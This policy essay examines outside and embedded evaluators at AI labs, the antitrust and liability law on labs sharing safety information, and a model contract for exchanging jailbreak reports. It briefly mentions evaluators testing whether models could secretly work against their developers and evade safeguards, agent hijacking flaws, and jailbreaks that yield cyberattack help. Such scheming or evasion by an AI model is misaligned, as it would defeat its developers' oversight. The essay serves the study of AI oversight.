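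*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR, a private evaluator, had tried informal testing procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal agreements guaranteeing access. A 2024 essay, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, made a broader criticism. Its author later accepted a correction about Google, which had let outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and turn down or switch off its safety filters.

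Access improved later in 2024. In August, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI would let the US AI Safety Institute test its next major model early. The institute soon signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. NIST describes separate but complementary tests during a limited period before release. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the model came out.

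This kind of access has also led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards.

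On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without letting Britain's AISI test it first, although American testers had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

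Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". However, de Zoete's letter said AISI had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. Both statements could be true if American testers had finished with Astra before AISI received it.

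The reported request was for a delay, but a delay can use up the time for testing before launch. If a company allows three weeks for outside tests and the Americans need two, the British AISI has one week left. If the Americans need all three, AISI can test the model only after its release. A company's voluntary promise to the British government offers little protection against this, because the company has more to lose by refusing its own government than by breaking the promise.

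### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trained it or what its staff already know. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman matched the promise for OpenAI. Anthropic compares these embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. A bank does not choose its examiners, however, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

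Anthropic's agreement with METR, which it announced on 15 October, came close to fulfilling the promise. Anthropic gives six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It generally withholds model architecture but says it will try to share details when the stakes justify it.

OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed on 16 November. The fullest account is *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. Reuters described Anthropic's arrangements with METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which the table compares with OpenAI's agreements.

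| Evaluator | Host | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
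| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | After redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inside of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

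OpenAI's agreements are narrower and temporary. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote is less than METR had proposed. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

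Critics also focused on whom the evaluators may talk to. OpenAI has a list of approved employees for Apollo's team, and the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an evaluator can ask only about problems it already suspects. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

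Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, but they had worked closely with outside evaluators. Another of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

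That earlier investigation shows how much short visits can limit the work. According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, or at most 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people could put in about 500 working days over four months. The three visitors had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

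### Who decides what the public learns

Evaluators and developers disagreed most sharply about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without company editing, and OpenAI took a similar position. But two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, a week before it announced the METR agreement.

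Anthropic now gives evaluators one of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove certain confidential details. METR, at the third level, has the widest access and similar publication rights. If it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing information. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

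OpenAI told Reuters that it does not want to approve whole reports and usually removes only secret details. It was stricter a few months earlier. In a note on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI had given METR sensitive access for the evaluation, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

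Apollo's new agreement with OpenAI limits when it can publish what employees tell it. If an employee says, for example, that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from system records. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that Apollo cannot prove. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

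Even when a company has no veto, its redactions can keep readers from checking important parts of an outside evaluator's reasoning. METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this process down. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

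Still, evaluators have published criticism of companies that give them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk.

### Too few evaluators, and nobody to assign them

The same few organisations appear in almost all of these arrangements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its models had been tested before release by the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular). METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it also assists the EU's AI Office.

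Because there are so few evaluators, one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers. In 2026, ITPro reported that "misconfigurations" at Irregular had led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even the best-staffed arrangement may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice.

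A company invites an evaluator, they negotiate access, and the evaluator decides whether to accept the terms. No public body decides which developer most needs evaluators' time. Because evaluators are scarce, a well-known one has some bargaining power, but it can only choose among companies willing to let it in. METR now has teams assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that attracts less attention, or has more to hide, can avoid scrutiny by inviting nobody. Government institutes set their own priorities, but they also depend on companies for access, as AISI found in September.

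Money could increase the supply of outside evaluators but make them less independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, and some decline. METR relies on donations, although developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule would exclude many of the large firms that could hire and train people quickly.

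Protecting secrets also reduces the supply of evaluators. One idea in the autumn negotiations was to ban evaluators from working at two developers at once. The effect would depend on whether the ban applied to individuals or to whole organisations. Suppose three organisations each have 12 qualified people, and six developers each need a team of six. If the ban applies to individuals, each organisation can send separate teams to two developers, and all six developers get a team. If it applies to organisations, each can serve only one developer, so three developers get no team and half the evaluators have no embedded work.

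METR already separates its teams, so its researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see what the embedded team learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules make it easier for rival companies to trust the same evaluator, but they may also prevent a METR researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw at one developer from warning a colleague testing a similar model at another.

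## Antitrust, liability and the legal cover for sharing

Working with a competitor exposes a developer to lawsuits, even if the work is only on safety. Customers may claim that the companies used safety as an excuse to compete less. Accident victims may use a rival's warning to prove that a company knew of a danger, and the rival may claim that its secrets ended up in another company's product. Legal cover protects companies from such claims if they share within set limits. In 2026, developers, antitrust enforcers and paying subscribers disagreed over how much legal cover AI safety needs.

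### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it, and neither do two companies that separately make the same decision. But a court can infer an agreement without a signed document, from meetings and messages or from conduct that would make no business sense unless the rivals had a deal.

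Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, or "per se". Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then argue that it also benefits competition, for example by producing a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved that benefit with fewer restrictions.

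Safety is a limited defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had chosen competition, and a defendant could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Two AI developers could therefore defend joint testing by arguing that it improves their products, but probably not by arguing that racing each other is too dangerous.

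Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their loss. Suppose a court finds that an illegal agreement cost 10 million subscribers $20 each. The loss is $200 million, but the companies owe $600 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one company.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk for joint ventures in research, testing and production. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by its effects. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, which would be $200 million in the example. In return, the government publishes the partners' names and the venture's purpose.

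The Act doesn't make a venture lawful, and it leaves out the most sensitive kinds of cooperation. Partners get no protection for exchanging information about prices, costs or marketing unless the joint work reasonably requires it. They also get none for restricting one another's separate research, unless the restriction is necessary to protect the venture's secrets. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, says the Act only partly protects companies that want to slow AI development together.

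### From jailbreaks to a joint slowdown

The table applies these rules to four things that developers might do together. The outcome of a real case would depend on its facts.

| Act | Likely treatment in the US | Main legal risk | Help from the research Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging jailbreaks | Weighed by its effects, usually lawful | Shutting out smaller rivals | Possible, as part of joint research |
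| Cross-testing | Weighed by its effects, usually lawful | Testers learn a rival's product plans | Likely |
| Sharing release dates | Weighed by its effects, but can be evidence of collusion | Companies time their launches to avoid competing | Only if the joint work requires the dates |
| Agreeing to slow down | Possibly illegal in itself | Less output and innovation | None |

Exchanging jailbreaks has the most official support. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement on cybersecurity, which an analysis on Mondaq proposes as a model for AI. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to harm competition. They distinguished attack signatures and defensive measures from information on prices, customers or strategic plans. A jailbreak report resembles an attack signature because it describes how a safeguard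 fails and reveals little about the sender's business.

The companies could still face antitrust claims over how they use the shared information. They can exchange lists of accounts that appear to be copying their models and each decide independently whether to block them, but if they agree that all of them will, the blocked customers could sue for a group boycott. A small developer could also object if the large ones excluded it from a shared pool that was necessary for building safe models.

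The research Act covers testing, so cross-testing fits it well. Testers need access to the rival's model but not to its prices or launch schedule. Testing unreleased models is riskier because it shows a competitor what is coming, and the companies would have to keep their testers separate from their product staff.

A single exchange of release dates can both improve safety and harm competition. Suppose company A plans to launch in March because it expects B to do the same. If B reveals that its model won't be ready before June, A can spend three more months on testing, but it can also keep charging customers for its old model during that time. Developers can often avoid the problem by giving their dates only to an outside evaluator, who needs them to plan tests.

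A joint slowdown is the hardest kind of agreement to defend. Holland & Knight warns that a safety rationale is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition. The firm thinks a court would look very differently at companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. Capability checkpoints fall between the two. Under such a rule, a developer whose model could hack well enough on its own would need certain safety certificates before continuing development. Customers might get a safer product, but the companies would also have agreed on when to stop developing.

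### The European rule

EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly coordinate without a formal deal. In its discussion of pricing algorithms, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European enforcers can bring a case based on a concerted practice or an exchange of information alone. Swapping release dates could therefore be enough to bring a case. But the EU treaty exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they are liable if they are wrong.

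In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had agreed on the size of tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tank. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for test results, but not on doing only the legal minimum.

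### The dispute over a waiver

The American argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to join (Business Standard, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'*, 2026).

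Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. The two positions are compatible because a company can strengthen its own testing and give evaluators access on its own, but needs an agreement with its competitors to set a shared limit on the speed of development.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central claim, that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This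 claim closely resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public statements. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs also rely on a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If the companies later slowed down together, the plaintiffs could use that statement to argue that the companies must have had a deal.

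However, endorsing an essay is different from agreeing on terms, and the public statements set no speed limit or date. The July statement asked the government to support a global slowdown, and the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly lobby for regulation. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for new laws or an exemption, and that each may slow down on its own. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement had already harmed them, which is difficult less than a week after the essay.

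Anthropic has since slowed down alone. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei said he hoped such steps would be useful to others. A delay by one company is lawful, but if rivals responded with similar delays, plaintiffs could describe the announcement as an invitation to collude.

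Antitrust enforcers were sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's analysis quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for large companies to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Two officials from the Biden administration reached similar conclusions. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, so such work needs no exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing laws deal with dangerous products.

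In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a waiver covering only conversations between companies. Some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

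Supporters of a waiver can reply that the Justice Department's approval does not stop a private lawsuit, such as one from a subscriber. Official guidance describes what the agencies will prosecute, and courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The engineers' case may also prevent a judge from weighing a lower risk of disaster against less competition. If a slowdown is necessary and no company can slow down alone without falling too far behind its competitors, current law may therefore prohibit the only agreement that would help.

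Opponents can point out that developers can already exchange attacks and test each other's models, and that a broad waiver would mainly add the power to limit competition. Outsiders could hardly tell whether the companies were using it for safety or profit. In the 1950s, for example, American carmakers agreed to share pollution-control technology free of charge. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging they had used this cooperation to delay installing the technology. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

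Regulation could slow every developer without letting the companies choose the limits. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an American Conservative article opposing Amodei's plan, quotes him as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. These advantages weaken the case for a permanent antitrust exemption, but not for a temporary one while Congress has passed no such law.

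### Meetings, guidance and existing exceptions

The White House Accord of 29 September commits six companies to regular meetings on standards, but it doesn't give them an antitrust waiver. Presidential support is not a reliable defence either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices argued that government officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave them no immunity.

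Companies can also use standards meetings to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal to approve them failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading steel producer. Companies that meet under the Accord can reduce this risk by inviting outsiders, keeping records and leaving launch plans off the agenda.

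Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so the survey doesn't measure the opinion of the whole profession. But the Chamber's members might be expected to welcome exemptions, so the experts' lack of support for one is more informative.

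The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September but had not published any by early December. Companies have less general advice now because, in December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. But in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and lists several routes that differ in protection and oversight.

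The Defense Production Act already provides something close to an antitrust waiver. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence, and participants who follow the terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify. An agreement under the Act would also involve more government supervision than the conversations Amodei proposed.

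### Warnings, secrets and public records

Even if antitrust law allows one company to warn another about a flaw, the warning can hurt the recipient in court. An accident victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm, and a dated email describing the flaw makes this much easier. A court may also add punitive damages if the company knowingly ignored a danger. A confidentiality agreement offers little help, because the victim's lawyers can demand relevant documents. US evidence rules stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't exclude warnings the company received before the accident.

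Under a 2005 American law on patient safety, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialised organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in malpractice suits. Patients still have access to their ordinary medical records. A similar law for AI could protect what developers write to one another about a flaw while leaving the original test results and incident logs available as evidence.

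Such protection could also make a company less likely to fix a flaw it has been warned about. In the earlier example, a company expected to lose 5 from a flaw, or 15 if it ignored a rival's warning, and the repair cost 8. If the law kept the warning out of court, the company could receive it without added legal risk. But its expected loss would stay at 5 even if it ignored the warning, so it would have no financial reason to spend 8 on the repair.

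Suppose the law instead protected only companies that repaired the flaw. A company that received a warning would then make the repair, at a cost of 8, because ignoring the warning would cost 15 on average. But without the warning its expected cost would be only 5, so it would rather not be warned. It would accept a warning only if someone paid at least 3 towards the repair or the law required it to.

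Trade secret law creates problems for both the developer that sends safety information and the one that receives it. The sender keeps trade secret protection only if it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so it needs a confidentiality agreement before describing its safeguards to a rival. The recipient risks being accused of copying if it later launches something similar. It can protect itself by recording what its engineers had already built and restricting who reads the rival's information. These precautions slow down warnings that may be urgent.

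Sharing with a government agency adds the risk of public disclosure. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, although it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm to use that exemption. Many jailbreak reports would probably qualify, but the agency first decides whether the exemption applies, and state and foreign agencies follow other laws. The Frontier Model Forum is a private body not covered by the Act, which is one reason for developers to share through it instead of through a government agency.

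### What a sharing law can achieve

Congress has already provided most of this cover for cybersecurity information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, descriptions of security flaws and defensive measures. It blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and it exempts exchanges between companies from antitrust law. The exemption goes further than the 2014 policy statement because it also binds private plaintiffs. Companies that send information to the government keep their trade secret protection, and the public cannot obtain the information through records requests. Before sharing, a company must remove personal data it knows is unrelated to the threat.

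The 2015 Act probably covers sharing a prompt that makes an AI agent leak passwords, since that is an attack on a computer system. It is less clear whether the Act covers sharing a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, because the system remains intact and no data is stolen. A defence bill that the House has passed would add a definition of AI to the Act, but the Act would still protect only sharing about cybersecurity.

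Companies also can't rely on the Act remaining in force. It lapsed when its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed again briefly in early 2026. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups warned in July that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find and fix security flaws. Congress has extended the Act only until 11 December 2026.

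The House bill would renew the cyber information-sharing law until 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support this. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists on adding a provision on free speech. Short extensions protect existing exchanges but give a company little reason to spend a year building a new one.

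Sharing declined even while the Act was continuously in force. In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The inspector general attributed the decline partly to a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and criticised the lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping participants. Private companies may not have lost interest to the same extent, since one large contributor can account for much of the total and the figures exclude sharing through other channels. Still, the decline shows that legal protection cannot keep a system useful if its main contributors leave.

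Removing legal cover can quickly disrupt a working system. Technology companies had long voluntarily scanned messages in Europe for known images of child sexual abuse and reported what they found. In December 2020, EU privacy rules for telephone companies began to apply to online messaging too, and the scanning lost its clear legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. In the first 18 weeks after the change, EU-related reports to the American centre that collects them fell by 58 percent. A temporary exception permitting the scanning took effect in August 2021.

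Google and Microsoft said they would continue scanning during the gap, so companies responded differently to the same legal uncertainty. The fall in reports also depended heavily on Facebook, which sent a large share of all reports. Still, the law was the main thing that had changed. Facebook already had the software and staff, and it was reporting crimes by its users, not its own mistakes.

AI developers are in a similar position when they exchange lists of accounts that may be copying their models. They have a channel and a commercial reason to use it, so clearer antitrust guidance could lead to more sharing fairly quickly. The Forum's 2025 agreement shows that they could start without a waiver. Companies have less reason to report their own failures. Legal cover would reduce the legal risk, but the sender would still reveal its weaknesses to competitors and might get nothing useful in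 return. The 2015 Act expressly creates no duty to share, so a company can keep every serious flaw to itself without violating it.

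## Binding by contract and by membership rules

Developers can create a duty to share without waiting for a law, either by signing a contract with one another or by joining a body that can discipline its members.

### A contract among four developers

Suppose developers A, B, C and D each sell a frontier model and agree to share test access and warnings. The table sets out the terms of their contract.

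| Clause | Term |
|---|---|
| What each member owes | 20 working days of test access a year to each partner; a written report of any serious jailbreak within 72 hours |
| Reciprocity | A member that gives a partner fewer days gets equally few back; warnings continue |
| Permitted use | Testing and repair only; no training on the outputs of a partner's model |
| Retention | Testers delete outputs after 90 days; hosts keep no test prompts |
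| Publication | Testers may publish 60 days after telling the host; the host may remove only secrets and attack instructions |
| Audit | An outside auditor reads each member's log of flaws for two randomly chosen quarters a year |
| Remedy | $5 million per missed report, paid from a deposit of $10 million |
| Leaving | 180 days' notice, during which all duties continue |
| Minimum participation | The contract needs at least three members to start and to continue |

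A duty to share "promptly" would let a company send its warning after the danger had passed. The four companies therefore define a serious jailbreak as one that gets dangerous biological or cyber help in at least one attempt in ten, and the 72-hour deadline for sharing it starts when a second employee reproduces it. The drawback of this precise threshold is that the contract doesn't cover an attack that works nine times in a hundred. Testing partners' models also takes up scarce staff time. A team of four that spends 20 days on each of three partners' models uses 240 working days, about a year of one evaluator's time.

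The reciprocity clause stops a member from testing its partners' models while keeping its own closed. It doesn't apply to warnings, because cutting off a company's warnings would leave its customers exposed. Equal exchange suits companies of similar size, but a small developer may lack the staff to use 60 days of access, or may not have a model that others want to test. A contract can let it contribute something else instead, much as contracts for influenza virus samples require vaccine makers to give something in return.

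Without limits on use, a tester could distil the partner's model. The four could also cap the number of questions a tester may ask, but a low cap weakens the tests. If a dangerous answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

The retention clause protects both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that evaluators who use a developer's interface hand over their test questions in plain text, so a developer that kept the questions could train on them. It also describes a trial of "double blind" testing on a small Google model, which aims to protect both the questions and the model. Deleting outputs makes it harder for a tester to defend its findings later, so the four allow 90 days.

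The 60-day rule on publication prevents a host from suppressing a bad result and a tester from announcing a rival's flaw in the week of that rival's launch. However, the public may use a flawed model while it waits for the results.

The audit is the main protection against withholding, but it lets one auditing firm see four companies' worst failures, which makes that firm a target for spies. The audit also gives employees a reason to write less down, so the contract has to require a complete log.

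If a report usually costs its sender $2 million in exposure and staff time, and the audit catches half of all omissions, the penalty must be at least $4 million to deter withholding. The deposit lets the partners collect without a long lawsuit, but it ties up money that a smaller company may need.

Contract law limits how far the four can raise this penalty. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not if its purpose is to punish. If a missing report costs each of three partners about $1.7 million in late repairs and duplicated work, $5 million is defensible. If the audit caught only one omission in ten, the penalty would have to be $20 million to deter omissions, and a court might refuse to enforce that, so improving detection is safer than raising the penalty.

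The notice period stops a company from resigning on the day it finds something embarrassing. But it also keeps a company in an arrangement it may have good reason to leave, for example because a partner has leaked its secrets.

A minimum participation clause keeps members from paying for an exchange that has become too small to benefit them. Suppose each member spends $3 million a year on lawyers, secure facilities and the auditor, and each partner brings it a net benefit of $2 million. A member with two partners gains $1 million a year, but a member with one loses $1 million, so the contract lapses below three members. The drawback is that two companies that still want to cooperate must negotiate again.

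### One missed report

On day 0, a tester at C finds prompts that get C's new model to help with a cyberattack in 18 of 100 attempts. A colleague reproduces the result on day 1, so C must report it by day 4. C plans to launch the model on day 10. A manager marks the flaw "under investigation", and C reports nothing.

C profits on average by staying silent. Disclosure usually costs $2 million, but it would cost $4 million so close to a launch, because rivals could exploit the news and the repair might delay the release. The expected penalty for silence is only $2.5 million, since the auditor examines half of all quarters. The four could have prevented this by auditing every quarter in which a member launches a model, which would have raised the expected penalty to $5 million.

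The auditor happens to choose this quarter and finds the entry on day 62. C sends the report the next day. B's and D's models resist the prompts, but A's model fails, and A needs five days to repair it. If C had reported on day 4, A could have finished by day 9. Instead, A finishes on day 68, so its customers use a vulnerable model for 59 extra days.

C argues that the 72 hours never started because its review committee had not confirmed the flaw. The arbitrator rejects this on day 100 because under the contract the 72 hours start with the second employee's test. The $5 million goes from C's deposit to the three partners in equal shares. Nobody compensates A's customers, who are not parties to the contract.

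On day 105, C announces that it will leave. It remains bound until day 285, so when it finds another serious jailbreak on day 200, it has to report that one too. A, B and D continue without C because they still meet the minimum. If D also left, the contract would end.

An industry body doesn't have to renegotiate its terms with every member, but it still has to enforce them, and some bodies have done this much better than others.

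### The chemical industry's code

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which it required all its members to adopt. The code covered pollution, accidents, transport and other risks. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel members, but by the end of the 1990s it had not expelled any for breaking the code.

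In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known test of the code, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to follow chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Pollution fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the results suggest that members improved more slowly.

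Members also tended to pollute more for their size than non-members. A firm with a poor pollution record has more to gain from a respected label, particularly if nobody checks whether the firm deserves it. Simply comparing the two groups is misleading because they differed before the code existed.

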